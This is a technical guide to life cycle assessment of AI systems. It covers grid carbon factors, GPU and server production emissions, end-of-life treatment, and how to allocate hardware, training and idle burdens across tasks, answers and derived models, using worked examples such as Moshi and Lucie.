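There are at least three defensible ways to calculate the carbon intensity of a data centre's electricity. A location-based factor is the average for all electricity on the local grid. A market-based factor is based on the contracts the operator has signed, such as a purchase agreement with a wind farm or certificates for renewable electricity. Electricity without such a contract is assigned the carbon intensity of the residual mix, the supply left on the grid after other buyers have claimed the clean part. A marginal factor is the carbon intensity of the power stations that change their output when demand changes.

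The chatbot's 1,000 answers take 0.16 kWh. The residual factor below is invented, like the rest of the example.

| Factor | g CO₂e per kWh | Electricity for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based average | 400 | 64 g |
| Market-based, certificates for every kWh | 0 | 0 g |
| Market-based, no certificates | 450 | 72 g |
| Marginal, with a gas plant responding | 500 | 80 g |

Company accounts usually count certified wind power as zero emissions, though an LCA should still include emissions from making the turbines. Counting the electricity as zero reduces the chatbot's total from 65.6 g to 1.6 g, all of which comes from hardware. This can happen without any physical change, since the data centre may still use gas power at night while the certificates come from a wind farm built years ago. The claim to have cut emissions is much stronger if the contract financed a new wind farm.

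An attributional study should lead with the location-based result and may show the market-based one beside it. Marginal factors suit consequential questions, such as whether to postpone a training run until the afternoon. Combining marginal and location-based figures can give nonsensical results. For example, if delaying a job avoids 80 g at the marginal rate, subtracting that from a location-based total of 64 g gives −16 g.

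Carbon intensity also changes with the hour, the season and the weather, as Bahi and colleagues note. A yearly average is adequate for a chatbot that runs day and night, but for a training run of a few days it is better to match the power log to hourly grid data.

Even location-based averages can differ greatly depending on the source. Morand and colleagues report that published factors for France's low-carbon electricity range from 20 to 100 g per kilowatt-hour. The table applies four of these factors to the 5.2 GWh that Moshi used. Hardware adds 105 tonnes in each case.

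| French factor | Where it appears | Moshi's electricity | Hardware's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.7 g | Lucie study, for 2024 | 113 t | 48% |
| 41 g | López-Rauhut and colleagues, for 2024 | 213 t | 33% |
| 57 g | Original BLOOM assessment, for 2022 | 296 t | 26% |
| 90 g | Falk and colleagues, for 2022 | 468 t | 18% |

Some of the spread reflects real change, since the figures are for different years. For 2022, Falk and colleagues think the 57 g describes electricity generated in France, while their 90 g also accounts for imports, exports and losses on the way to the customer. The 90 g figure is the right one for a data centre, which uses electricity as delivered. Factors can also differ in whether they include mining the fuel and building the power station.

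Location makes an even larger difference. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated that the electricity for Moshi would have caused 183 tonnes of emissions in Sweden, about 2,000 in the United States and 3,200 in Poland. Hardware would have made up only 3% of the total in Poland.

### Building up a server from its parts

Until recently, assessors had no measured figure for making an AI GPU. They used bottom-up models, which treat a device as the sum of its parts and estimate each part from something easy to look up. MLCA's model of a graphics card is

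card = chip area × impact per cm² + memory × impact per GB + base

The chip and the memory have their own terms because making silicon circuits takes a lot of energy and chemicals. The base covers the circuit board, heat sink, casing and other parts, and is the same for every card.

In Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, the parameters for carbon are 1.97 kg of CO₂e per cm² of chip, 3.45 kg per cm² of memory at 1.876 GB per cm², and a base of 33.4 kg. An H100 has a chip of 8.14 cm² and 80 GB of memory, so the result is

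(8.14 × 1.97) + (80 / 1.876 × 3.45) + 33.4 = 16.0 + 147.1 + 33.4 = 196.5 kg

Memory accounts for three-quarters of this. Its share was even larger in the 2024 version of the model, at 290 kg of the 330 kg estimated for an 80 GB A100. The chip term is probably too low in both versions, because its factor is based on Intel processors made in 2016 and 2017 with 14-nanometre technology, and the finer processes used for recent GPUs have a greater impact per cm².

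Morand and colleagues applied the 2026 version to 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013. Carbon per card rose as chips grew and memory increased by around 30% a year. Metal depletion stayed roughly constant, but the model could hardly have produced any other result, because the fixed base accounts for most of it (over 99% for an H100). A card with a much heavier copper heat sink would get the same figure as one with a lighter heat sink.

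The estimate of production emissions for the rest of the server comes from a model by Boavizta, a French association that publishes open data on digital equipment. The model bases emissions on chip area for processors, capacity for memory and solid-state drives, weight for power supplies, and server type for the casing. It assigns fixed values to hard drives, the motherboard and final assembly. For example, a 64 GB memory module with a density of 2.66 GB per cm² contains 24 cm² of silicon. At 2.20 kg of CO2e per cm², plus 5.2 kg for the rest of the module, the total is 58 kg of CO2e.

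Morand and colleagues tested their version of the model against Dell's life cycle assessments of two servers. It estimated 1,200 kg for one server and 1,600 kg for the other, compared with Dell's 1,343 kg and 1,709 kg. The errors for individual components were larger but partly cancelled out, because the model underestimated drives and overestimated several other components. It is therefore more reliable for estimating a whole server's total than for deciding which component to redesign.

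### Newer evidence on GPUs and TPUs

Falk and colleagues took apart an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. They weighed and measured the parts, dissolved the packaging of the larger chips in hot sulphuric acid to find the silicon inside, and ground up samples for chemical analysis. Production came to 127.6 kg of CO₂e, 82% of it from the main chip and its memory. Distribution, which they assumed was by air, and disposal brought the total to 141 kg. The BLOOM assessment had used a guess of 150 kg of CO₂e per GPU, which is close to this total.

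The dissection mainly affected the estimate for mineral and metal depletion, which chemical analysis raised by 33%. The heat sink, which is 98% copper by weight, accounts for 80% of the depletion from manufacturing but under 4% of the carbon. Falk and colleagues regard their figure for the voltage-regulating modules as a lower bound, because no database describes how factories make them. Other researchers can check the parts list, which is public, but not the commercial databases behind the impact factors.

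MLCA's 2026 parameters give about 123 kg for the same card. This apparently close match is not independent evidence, because Morand and colleagues took the base and the memory factor from a report that builds on this dissection.

*Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l’intelligence artificielle* (Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2026), written for the French environment agency, ADEME, covers eight cards, from a 2016 P100 to the GH200, which combines an H100 with a processor. The team dismantled every card but analysed the chemistry of only three, and it left out the GH200's cooling system. The English edition, *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, gives embodied carbon of 60 to 150 kg per card, including distribution and disposal. The report has not had a critical review, the outside check that ISO standards require for some public comparisons, though part of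 it was going through peer review.

NVIDIA's externally reviewed *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* reports 1,312 kg CO2e for a baseboard with eight GPUs, from raw materials to the factory gate. It covers only carbon. Memory accounts for 42% of the total, other chips for 25% and cooling parts for 18%. The Lucie study assigns each GPU an eighth of the total, 164 kg. This includes a share of the board and of the chips that connect the GPUs, so an assessor who adds those parts separately would count them twice. NVIDIA collected supplier data for over 92% of the product by weight, but weight is a weak measure of coverage for electronics.

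For the newer B200, NVIDIA reports production emissions of 2,274 kg per baseboard, or 284 kg per GPU, 73% more than for the H100. Peak computing speed rose by 125%, so production emissions per unit of peak speed fell by 23%. Replacing eight H100s with eight B200s therefore increases a buyer's production emissions, but buying only enough B200s to match the previous peak speed reduces them.

These sources disagree most about memory. NVIDIA's figure for the H100 works out to 0.85 kg per GB, while Morand and colleagues used about 3.6 kg in 2024 and 1.8 kg in 2026. For an 80 GB card, the highest and lowest factors give results about 220 kg apart, a difference larger than NVIDIA's estimate for the entire GPU. The ranking of cards with different amounts of memory may therefore depend on which factor the assessor uses.

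Packaging can also affect production emissions, which a formula based only on chip area and memory cannot capture. In *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026) at imec, the Belgian research centre whose factory model NVIDIA also uses, modelled a GPU made of several small chips. Doubling both the computing units and the memory raised production emissions by 89% when the added parts went on top of the existing ones (3D) and by 141% when they went alongside (2.5D). Emissions per computing unit therefore fell by about 5% in the 3D design and rose by about 20% in the 2.5D design.

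Google studied its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025). Falk and colleagues consider the study's manufacturing data the most comprehensive published, though the data cover only carbon. The study reports grams of CO₂e per exaFLOP (a billion billion arithmetic operations) over the hardware's whole life. Google logged emissions and operations every five minutes and adjusted for differences in how busy each chip generation was. The TPU v6e, from late 2024, emits a third as much per operation as the older v4i, but its peak speed is five to seven times as high. If both run at the same fraction of their peak, an hour on the newer chip therefore emits about twice as much. Operators benefit from the lower emissions per operation only if they use the extra operations or buy fewer chips.

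The table gathers the production figures. Much of the spread comes from what each one includes.

| Source | Hardware | What the figure covers | kg CO₂e per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEME | Eight types of card | Card, including distribution and disposal | 60–150 |
| Falk and colleagues | A100, 40 GB | Card | 128 |
| NVIDIA | H100, 80 GB | Card and share of baseboard | 164 |
| NVIDIA | B200, 180 GB | Card and share of baseboard | 284 |
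| Morrison and colleagues | Server with eight GPUs | Card and share of server | 463 |
| Lucie study | Server with four H100s | Card and share of server | 514 |
| López-Rauhut and colleagues | Server with eight H100s | Card and share of server | 679 |

Morrison and colleagues took their figure from the BLOOM assessment because NVIDIA had not yet published one. The figure combines 2,500 kg for a similar server with a guess of 150 kg for each GPU.

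### Inside Moshi's servers

The 679 kg for Moshi shows how much of a server's burden lies outside the GPU. The table breaks down the burden of one of Moshi's servers, using numbers from López-Rauhut and colleagues.

| Component | Number | kg CO₂e each | Share of carbon | Share of resource depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | 270 | 40% | 17% |
| Memory module | 32 | 58 | 34% | 25% |
| Solid-state drive | 10 | 39 or 72 | 12% | 6% |
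| Power supply | 6 | 73 | 8% | 36% |
| Processor | 2 | 47 | 2% | 10% |
| Case, motherboard and assembly | 1 | 223 | 4% | 6% |

GPUs account for the most carbon emissions, closely followed by memory modules. Each module accounts for about a fifth as much carbon as a GPU, but there are four times as many modules. Power supplies contribute the most to the depletion of minerals and other resources. The last column understates the GPUs' contribution because their figure covers only minerals and metals, while the others also include fossil resources. The table omits fans, network cards and the chips that link the GPUs.

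The figure of 270 kg per GPU is questionable. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute it to the ADEME report, but it is far above the 60 to 150 kg that ADEME gives for its eight cards. The 80 GB H100 is not one of those eight, so the figure may have been extrapolated using the report's model for other cards. If 164 kg is right, the server's production emissions fall by 16%, and memory modules overtake GPUs as the largest source. With either figure, counting only the GPUs would miss well over half of the server's production emissions.

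### Cooling plant and buildings

Few studies count the manufacture of equipment other than servers. The Lucie study includes 612 tonnes of CO₂e for making the cooling system and 268 tonnes for the equipment that distributes and secures the power. The total of 880 tonnes exceeds the 748 tonnes for the GPUs and their servers, but the cooling and power equipment lasts much longer. Spread over 20 years for cooling and 25 for power, its emissions come to 41 tonnes a year, compared with 75 for the servers over ten years. The cooling and power figures are rough because the study reused them from a 2020 estimate for Jean Zay, made before the H100 servers arrived.

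Cooling systems also leak refrigerant. The Jean Zay supercomputer loses 14 kg a year of a refrigerant that warms the climate 1,430 times as much as carbon dioxide per kilogram. That makes 20 tonnes of CO₂e a year, although the study reports 15. Electricity meters don't measure these emissions, so the assessor needs the maintenance records, which show how much refrigerant technicians added.

The studies leave out buildings, but a rough estimate can be made for a hypothetical new data centre with 10,000 m² of floor. If construction emits 1,000 kg per m² and the building lasts 50 years, its construction emissions average 200 tonnes a year. If it houses 20,000 GPUs that work 80% of the time, construction adds 1.4 g per GPU-hour, compared with 32 g for the server hardware behind Moshi. On these numbers, the building contributes little carbon but too much to exclude under a 1% cut-off. If the data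 centre were half empty, the building's emissions per GPU-hour would double.

### End of life

A retired GPU may be resold, recycled, incinerated, sent to landfill, informally dismantled or illegally exported. Most assessments omit the end-of-life phase, partly for lack of data and partly because, as Morand and colleagues observe, people commonly assume that disposal emits few greenhouse gases. NVIDIA omits it because it depends on what the customer does.

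Lees-Perasso and colleagues, like Falk and colleagues before them, used a formula from Ecosystem, a French organisation that handles electronic waste. Per kilogram of equipment, it is

impact = collection and sorting + *R* × recycling + *V* × energy recovery + (1 − *R* − *V*) × disposal

where *R* is the fraction of the material that goes to recycling and *V* the fraction that a plant burns for energy. Suppose collection and sorting emit 0.2 kg of CO₂e per kilogram, recycling 1 kg, burning 2.5 kg and landfill 0.1 kg. If 40% of the material goes to recycling, 30% to energy recovery and 30% to landfill, the result is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.75 + 0.03 = 1.38 kg, or about 2 kg for a 1.5 kg card.

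This version gives no credit for the new metal that recycling replaces. If a recycler recovered 90% of the copper in an A100's heat sink, a full credit could cancel around 70% of the metal depletion from making the card. The account for the next product to use that copper would then have to include the cancelled depletion, or neither account would. Giving no credit is more cautious, especially when nobody has confirmed that the card reached a recycler.

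The published carbon result is close to the invented one. Falk and colleagues put disposal at 1.5% of the A100's embodied emissions, or about 2 kg. Even if the true figure were five times as high, it would add only 8 kg to the 128 kg emitted in making the card. But disposal accounts for a much larger share of toxicity. For a card that runs in France for three years, it causes at least 35% of the harm to freshwater life over the whole life cycle, including electricity.

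Both figures cover only legal treatment. The databases contain nothing on informal disposal, where workers may burn cables or strip boards with acid, so the true toxicity is probably higher. Falk and colleagues also lacked data on how much equipment is collected in each country, so they used the same model for France and Iowa. An assessor can include disposal in a carbon total with some confidence, but should present toxicity as a lower bound and mark uncollected waste as unknown.

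Reuse delays all of this and may avoid the production of a new card. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running language models on discarded GPUs, describes two ways to count the production emissions of a second-hand card. The first spreads all of them over the second life, with an adjustment for reliability. The second counts none of them, because they have already happened. Counting none is consistent if the first owner has counted them all. But the first owner's account may already assume a second life, as the Lucie study does by spreading the production of its servers over six years of intensive use and four of lighter use. The second owner then has to count the remainder.

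Whichever rule the assessor picks, the old card's electricity counts. Suppose a second-hand server needs 0.3 kWh more, including cooling, to do the work of one GPU-hour on a new server, and that making the new one adds 32 g per GPU-hour, as for Moshi. Reuse then emits less only on grids below about 107 g per kilowatt-hour. If the buyer would otherwise have bought new equipment, reuse would reduce emissions in France, increase them in Poland and save metals in both. For an actual service, the best evidence would be the operator's disposal records, showing how many cards it sold, how many a named recycler received and how many nobody can trace.

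## Dividing shared burdens among models, users and answers

A server outlasts most of the jobs it runs, a model serves many users, and its parameters may be reused in other models. The assessor therefore has to divide the burden of making hardware among tasks, and the burden of developing a model among its answers and the models built from it. Under ISO 14044, assessors should avoid allocation where they can, for instance by splitting a process into parts that each serve one product. Where they can't, physical relationships take priority over economic ones. Assessors can check any allocation rule by imagining that everyone who shares the burden applies it. The shares should add up to the total burden.

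### Hardware over tasks

Morand and colleagues spread production impacts evenly over the hours that the hardware works:

embodied share = production impact × hours used by the task ÷ hours used over the hardware's life

The result depends heavily on the denominator. The table applies the formula to a GPU with production emissions of 164 kg of CO₂e, NVIDIA's figure for the H100.

| Life | Time in use | Lifetime hours used | CO₂e per GPU-hour |
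|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 85% | 44,676 | 3.7 g |
| 5 years | 80% | 35,040 | 4.7 g |
| 4 years | 60% | 21,024 | 7.8 g |
| 5 years | 20% | 8,760 | 18.7 g |

Morand and colleagues use the values in the top row, which come from the Jean Zay supercomputer. In their study of distillation, Attieh and colleagues assume a five-year hardware life and utilization of 80% for training and 20% for inference. An hour of inference therefore carries four times as much embodied carbon as an hour of training. That is reasonable if the operator uses separate machines for the two jobs. But if one card is busy 80% of the time and splits those hours equally between them, applying each job's rate would assign 410 kg of embodied carbon to a card whose manufacture emitted 164 kg.

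The opposite error is to divide by calendar time. Fernandez and colleagues assign emissions to each workload according to its length as a fraction of the hardware's usable lifetime, and they describe the best method as an open research problem. If an assessor takes that lifetime to be four calendar years, or 35,040 hours, each GPU-hour is assigned 4.7 g. The workloads on a card in use 60% of the time would then account for only 98 kg, leaving the other 66 kg uncounted. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* avoids this by dividing the yearly emissions of Jean Zay's H100 servers by the 11.4 million GPU-hours that researchers used, not the 12.75 million available.

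### Time, energy, capacity or money

Morand and colleagues assume that a task occupies whole servers, so they need only time as an allocation key. When tasks share a machine, the choice of key matters. Suppose a chatbot and a translation model share an 80 GB GPU for 1,000 hours, which account for 4 kg of embodied carbon. The chatbot takes up 60 GB of the memory and the translation model the other 20 GB. The chatbot also uses 70% of the electricity and earns 90% of the revenue.

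| Key | Chatbot's share | Embodied carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the GPU | 50% | 2.0 kg |
| Energy | 70% | 2.8 kg |
| Memory occupied | 75% | 3.0 kg |
| Revenue | 90% | 3.6 kg |

The shares add up to the total under every allocation key, so the choice of key has to rest on what causes the burden. Energy is the natural key for electricity but a weak one for manufacturing, because the burden of making a chip is the same however heavily the chip is later used. Memory is a better key for embodied carbon if the operator buys more GPUs whenever memory runs out. ITU and ETSI accept any suitable measure of usage for shared infrastructure, such as energy or time, and divide the burdens of networks and storage according to data volume.

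Shared burdens should be divided by revenue only as a last resort, because a price cut would lower a service's footprint without any physical change, and people who use a free version would be assigned none of the burden. Bistline and colleagues allow this method in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, for cases where a cloud provider reports AI and other services as one total.

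None of these keys reflects when a service needs the hardware. Suppose a chatbot needs 100 GPUs for 12 hours during the day, and an archive needs 1,200 GPU-hours a day for translation that can run at any time. Both use 1,200 GPU-hours a day, so a key based on GPU time splits the hardware's burden equally. But the operator has to buy 100 GPUs for the chatbot anyway, and the translation can run on them at night.

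The Shapley value, a method from game theory, takes this into account. It averages what each user adds over every order in which the users could arrive. If the chatbot comes first, it adds 100 GPUs and the archive adds none. If the archive comes first, it adds 50 GPUs running day and night, and the chatbot adds another 50. On average, the chatbot is responsible for 75 GPUs and the archive for 25. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) describes a method of this kind that divides the embodied carbon of data centres, including that of the capacity operators install for peak demand.

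### Many answers in one batch

Electricity raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a GPU processes many requests together and its energy reading covers only the total. Operators usually divide this total by tokens. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice against measured Shapley values. For a batch of eight requests, they ran all 255 possible combinations of those requests on the GPU. For larger batches, they estimated the values from samples.

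They found that each step of the model uses a fixed amount of energy, mostly to read the parameters from memory, plus an amount that depends on each request's tokens. The Shapley value then has a simple form when all the requests start together:

energy of a request = its own energy + an equal part of the fixed energy of every step it takes part in

A request with a long prompt and a short answer takes part in few steps. In one batch on an H100, a request with 4,157 prompt tokens and 124 output tokens was responsible for 127 joules. Splitting the batch's energy in proportion to tokens assigned it 356 joules, even with output tokens weighted five times as heavily as prompt tokens, as in commercial prices. The same method assigned only 228 joules to a request with 987 prompt tokens and 413 output tokens, which was responsible for 357.

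Across batches of 8 to 256 requests, the token split's errors added up to between 13% and 61% of the total energy. That sum counts each misassigned joule twice, as an excess for one request and a shortfall for another, so the split assigned roughly 7% to 31% of the energy to the wrong request. The formula's errors added up to at most 4.3%. These errors cancel out in an average over all of a service's traffic, but not in a figure for one customer who mostly requests short summaries of long documents.

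A request's fair share of the burden also depends on who else is using the service. When Luo and colleagues moved the same 32 requests from a batch of 32 to a batch of 256, each request's share fell to between 29% and 86% of its earlier value. Customers can't control the batch size, so operators should publish averages over a long period.

### Idle capacity

Luo and colleagues divide only the energy that GPUs use while serving requests. They leave out the energy used while idle between requests because no request causes it. That is a sensible basis for billing, but the shares add up to less than the metered total. ITU and ETSI require assessors to allocate the full life cycle impact of shared infrastructure to its users, so assessors also need a rule for dividing the idle energy.

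*FaasMeter* (2024), which measures the energy of small cloud programs, divides idle energy equally among the programs active in a given interval. Google's method, described in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024), divides the idle power of shared machines in proportion to the resources allocated to each user, weighted by the power those resources draw. Suppose a cluster uses 10 kWh while idle, with six GPUs allocated to one customer and two to another. An equal split assigns 5 kWh to each customer, while Google's rule assigns 7.5 kWh to the first and 2.5 kWh to the second.

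Google's rule suits AI services better, since a large service needs more spare capacity than a small one. It also gives customers a reason to release GPUs they don't need. Neither rule is fair if the operator keeps machines on standby for one customer, who should be assigned all of the idle energy from those machines.

### Recovered heat

Some data centres sell or give away their waste heat, so they have a second product. Jean Zay supplies about 6,500 MWh of heat a year to a district heating network, enough for around 1,500 newly built homes. The Lucie study leaves this out of its carbon total and reports it separately, as an energy reuse factor of 0.37. (The factor is the share of the energy consumed that is reused as heat. Dividing 6,500 MWh by the site's 21,864 MWh of electricity gives only 0.30, so the two figures probably have different bases.)

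The alternative is to subtract the emissions that the heat avoids. If the heat replaces gas heating at 230 g of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour, the credit is about 1,500 tonnes a year. Jean Zay's electricity emits about 470 tonnes a year at the French factor in the Lucie study, so the credit would make running the supercomputer look better than switching it off. A less efficient machine would give off more heat and receive a larger credit.

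The credit also depends on what the network would otherwise burn. If the alternative were a source that emits 50 g per kilowatt-hour, the credit would fall to 325 tonnes. If the heating company already advertises the heat as low-carbon, the same saving would be claimed twice. In an attributional study, the safest choice is to report recovered heat on a separate line. A consequential study of whether to connect a data centre to a heating network should include the avoided fuel, because the decision changes how much fuel is burned.

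### Development over answers

Fernandez and colleagues combine the burdens of a model in one formula:

impact per unit = inference + (hardware time × embodied impact ÷ hardware life) + (experiments + training) ÷ units over the model's life

One assessment of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters used a batch of processed requests as the functional unit and assumed a four-year life for GPUs. The impact per unit remained extremely sensitive to the model's total use until people had used the model at least tens of billions of times.

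A hypothetical model shows why the number is so high. Developing it emits 20 tonnes, and each answer emits 0.1 g, including hardware, so development emits as much as 200 million answers.

| Answers over the model's life | Development per answer | Total per answer | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 g | 2.1 g | 95% |
| 200 million | 0.1 g | 0.2 g | 50% |
| 2 billion | 0.01 g | 0.11 g | 9% |
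| 20 billion | 0.001 g | 0.101 g | 1% |

If the forecast of lifetime use is off by a factor of two, the result in the top row nearly doubles or halves, while the result in the bottom row changes by about 1% or less. The forecast matters more when inference is more efficient. If each answer emitted 0.01 g, development would emit as much as 2 billion answers.

### Forecasting lifetime use

An operator can estimate how many answers a model will give over its life by adding the number given so far to a forecast of the rest. Outsiders have to infer the total from revenue or user numbers, or scale up from open models. Bistline and colleagues assume that a leading commercial model emits 10,000 tonnes in training and processes 100 trillion tokens over its life, which gives 0.1 g of training emissions per 1,000 tokens. They base the emissions on Meta's disclosure for Llama 3.3, and the token count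 on about 100 million daily users, 500 tokens per query and two years of service. The token count implies nearly three queries per user per day, since one a day would give only 37 trillion tokens.

For a hypothetical company that uses 17.6 billion tokens a year, training makes up 32% of the total under these assumptions. That share falls to 5% if the model processes ten times as many tokens over its life, and rises to 83% if it processes a tenth as many. Bistline and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report training as a separate line until the field agrees on a rule. This is good advice for customers' reports too, because readers can then replace the uncertain figure without recalculating the rest.

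Retiring a model early leaves part of its development burden unassigned. Suppose the chatbot that gives 12 million answers a day has a development burden of 20 tonnes. The operator expects two years of service, or 8.76 billion answers, and assigns 2.3 mg to each. If a better model replaces it after six months, only 5 tonnes have been assigned. Dividing the 20 tonnes by the answers it actually gave raises the figure to 9.1 mg per answer. Bistline and colleagues recommend this correction and give the example of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-4. If the operator can't revise its published figures, it should report the missing 15 tonnes in the year of retirement and not add them to the new model. If a model stays in service longer than expected, the operator should stop assigning development burden to answers once it has assigned all 20 tonnes, or it will report more than the total.

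### Fine-tuned versions and distilled students

Developers often start from an existing model, and the new model's own training may be a tiny part of the total training behind it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates that fine-tuned models emit more per unit of computation than foundation models, but account for only a minor share of all training emissions. The footprint of a fine-tuned model can therefore depend mainly on how much of the existing model's training emissions are assigned to it.

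ITU and ETSI want assessors to divide a foundation model's embodied and pre-training impacts by estimated inference volumes and the number of derived models, where these figures are available. They do not explain how to combine the two. For other models used as inputs to new ones, they mention only the inference volumes of the later models. They warn that growing use will change these volumes, suggest looking at downloads and the time since release, and acknowledge that further guidance would help.

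It is better to divide a shared burden between models by the number of answers each one gives than to divide it equally. If an assessor divided 20 tonnes equally between a popular model and a student project that gives 1,000 answers, each of the project's answers would be assigned 10 kg.

Proposals for distillation are more specific. Attieh and colleagues assign the student a fraction λ of the teacher's training, with λ from 0 to 1. Their main experiments use λ = 1, which assumes that the teacher exists only to produce the student, and they did not test the whole range. They suggest λ = 1/*K* for a teacher with *K* students. The table compares possible rules for a teacher whose development emitted 1,000 tonnes. The teacher gives 4 billion answers, and its two students give 8 billion each.

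| Rule | Teacher | Each student | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher keeps everything (λ = 0) | 1,000 t | 0 t | 1,000 t |
| Everyone counts everything (λ = 1) | 1,000 t | 1,000 t | 3,000 t |
| Students split it equally (λ = 1/2) | 0 t | 500 t | 1,000 t |
| By number of answers | 200 t | 400 t | 1,000 t |

Attieh and colleagues compared six distillation methods for translation from English into Icelandic, Hindi and Spanish. In the main experiments, the teacher model had 209 million parameters and the students had 65 or 16 million. For the larger students, imitating the teacher's probabilities for each token generally gave the best balance of quality and emissions. Training on the teacher's translations became competitive for the smaller students, especially with less training data, because the teacher then had less text to translate.

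The number of tokens a student needs to offset its distillation depends far more on how the server runs than on the method. The small Icelandic student needed 285 million tokens at a batch size of 256, but only 0.44 million when the server translated one sentence at a time. Both thresholds assume λ = 1, at which the teacher's training cancels out. A smaller λ would lower them by assigning less of that training to the student. With λ = 1, producing a distilled student always emits more than producing its teacher, because the student's total includes the teacher's training plus its own. Attieh and colleagues report that this order held when they varied grid intensity, PUE, hardware life and utilisation, but they did not vary λ. With λ = 0, the student's production emissions could easily be lower than the teacher's.

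A separate test used λ = 0 because nobody had published the training emissions of the teachers, two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Distilling them into a model with 0.6 billion parameters emitted about 0.8 to 1.1 kg of CO₂e. With the teacher's training excluded from both options, the student offset these emissions after 9 to 13 million tokens. If a teacher's training had emitted 100 tonnes, a λ of 0.00001 would add 1 kg and roughly double the emissions from producing the student. The 0.8 to 1.1 kg is a fair measure of the emissions from distilling an existing model, but not of all the emissions behind the student.

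Bistline and colleagues favour λ = 0 as a general rule, under which the student is assigned the teacher's computing during distillation but none of the teacher's training. They compare this to recycling aluminium, where the recycled metal is assigned the energy of reprocessing but not that of the original smelting. The rule avoids double counting and rewards developers for reusing models. The comparison fails, however, if a company trains a large teacher solely to produce students and never offers it to users. The teacher then has no answers of its own, so its training would be missing from every per-answer figure unless it were divided among the students, as it should be. If the teacher also has users, it is fairer to split its training by the number of answers each model is expected to produce, and to use λ = 0 and λ = 1 as the limits of a sensitivity test.

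### Open models and strangers

The publisher of an open model cannot know how many answers the model will give, or how many new models others will make from it. The Lucie study therefore covers only the work that the model's developers were responsible for, and reports its 21 tonnes undivided. A total like this is useful to everyone who builds on the model, but someone still has to divide it among the answers and the derived models.

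ITU and ETSI discuss open-source development in an annex of non-binding examples. Open projects often publish their training times, hardware and energy use, and the annex recommends these logs as the preferred data source. When volunteers in several regions train a model together, the annex says assessors should record each region's grid factor and avoid counting earlier work twice. They should also collect power data for each type of device, since people may fine-tune the model on anything from a home graphics card to a TPU. Other developers' versions may continue after the original team stops, so it should be clear who will delete the data and dispose of the hardware. The annex gives no formula for dividing the impact of the original training among these versions.

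Downloads are a poor basis for dividing training emissions among a model's users, because a single download may serve millions of customers while thousands of others sit unused on laptops. It would be more practical for the publisher to declare a rate per token in advance. For example, spreading Lucie's 21 tonnes over 100 billion tokens would give 0.21 g per 1,000 tokens, which anyone who runs the model or a version of it could add to their own figure. If they generate only 40 billion tokens, they will account for 8.4 tonnes and the publisher will keep the other 12.6. If they generate 300 billion, the same rate would assign them 63 tonnes, three times what the training emitted. The publisher would therefore need to set an end date for the rate and ask the largest hosts for their token counts before renewing it.

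## Choosing environmental indicators

After allocation, the assessor has an inventory of every substance released and every resource extracted per functional unit. The inventory can have hundreds of entries, so the assessor converts them into a few indicators, each for one kind of impact. The choice of indicators can determine which system is rated better.

### From inventory to damage

To get an indicator, the assessor multiplies the amount of each substance by its characterisation factor and adds up the results. The chatbot's electricity emits 64 g of CO₂e per 1,000 answers. Suppose this consists of 61.6 g of carbon dioxide and 0.08 g of methane from leaking gas pipes. Over 100 years, a gram of fossil methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as a gram of carbon dioxide, so

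(61.6 × 1) + (0.08 × 30) = 64 g CO₂e

Over 20 years, the factor for methane is about 82, and the same inventory gives 68 g. Even using a single indicator therefore requires choosing a time horizon.

CO₂e is a midpoint indicator, which measures an impact partway between the emission and the harm. An endpoint indicator estimates the harm itself, for example to human health or ecosystems. ReCiPe 2016, a widely used set of factors, expresses ecosystem damage in species·yr, where one species·yr is the local loss of one species for one year. *BIRDS* (Shi and Ding, 2026), a study of how language models affect biodiversity, uses ReCiPe's 100-year factor of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ species·yr per kilogram of CO₂e. With this factor, the chatbot's 0.064 kg becomes 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ species·yr. Endpoints are closer to what people care about, but calculating them requires a model of how warming affects species, which adds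 uncertainty.

### Four common indicators

López-Rauhut and colleagues used four indicators in their assessment of the speech model Moshi:

- **Global warming potential** is the combined warming effect of greenhouse gases, in kilograms of CO₂e.
- **Primary energy** is the renewable and non-renewable energy taken from nature, in megajoules (MJ).
- **Water consumption** is the volume of water that does not return to its source, usually because it evaporates. Withdrawal is a larger figure that includes water returned after use.
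- **Abiotic depletion** is the using up of minerals and metals, and in some versions fossil fuels, in kilograms of antimony equivalent.

The primary energy assigned to electricity depends on accounting conventions. López-Rauhut and colleagues assign 12.8 MJ to a French kilowatt-hour, which contains 3.6 MJ of electricity. The difference is mainly due to nuclear plants, which lose most of their heat. They calculate the 12.8 MJ by dividing the non-renewable energy per kilowatt-hour (9.31 MJ) by the non-renewable share of generation (72.8%). They therefore assume that wind and hydropower need as much primary energy as nuclear power. Another common convention counts a renewable kilowatt-hour as 3.6 MJ, which gives a result of 10.3 MJ.

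Antimony is the reference substance for depletion. A metal's factor is its yearly extraction divided by the square of its reserve, relative to the same ratio for antimony. AFNOR prescribes the version in which the reserve is the estimated total in the Earth's crust. Gold has a factor of about 52 and copper about 0.0014, so one gram of gold counts the same as about 38 kg of copper. The indicator measures scarcity and does not cover pollution from mining.

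The hardware's share of Moshi's impact depends almost entirely on the indicator.

| Indicator | Moshi's total | Share from hardware production |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming potential | 319 tonnes CO₂e | 33% |
| Primary energy | 68 million MJ | 2% |
| Water consumption | 18.5 million litres | Not estimated |
| Abiotic depletion | 8.2 kg antimony equivalent | 97% |
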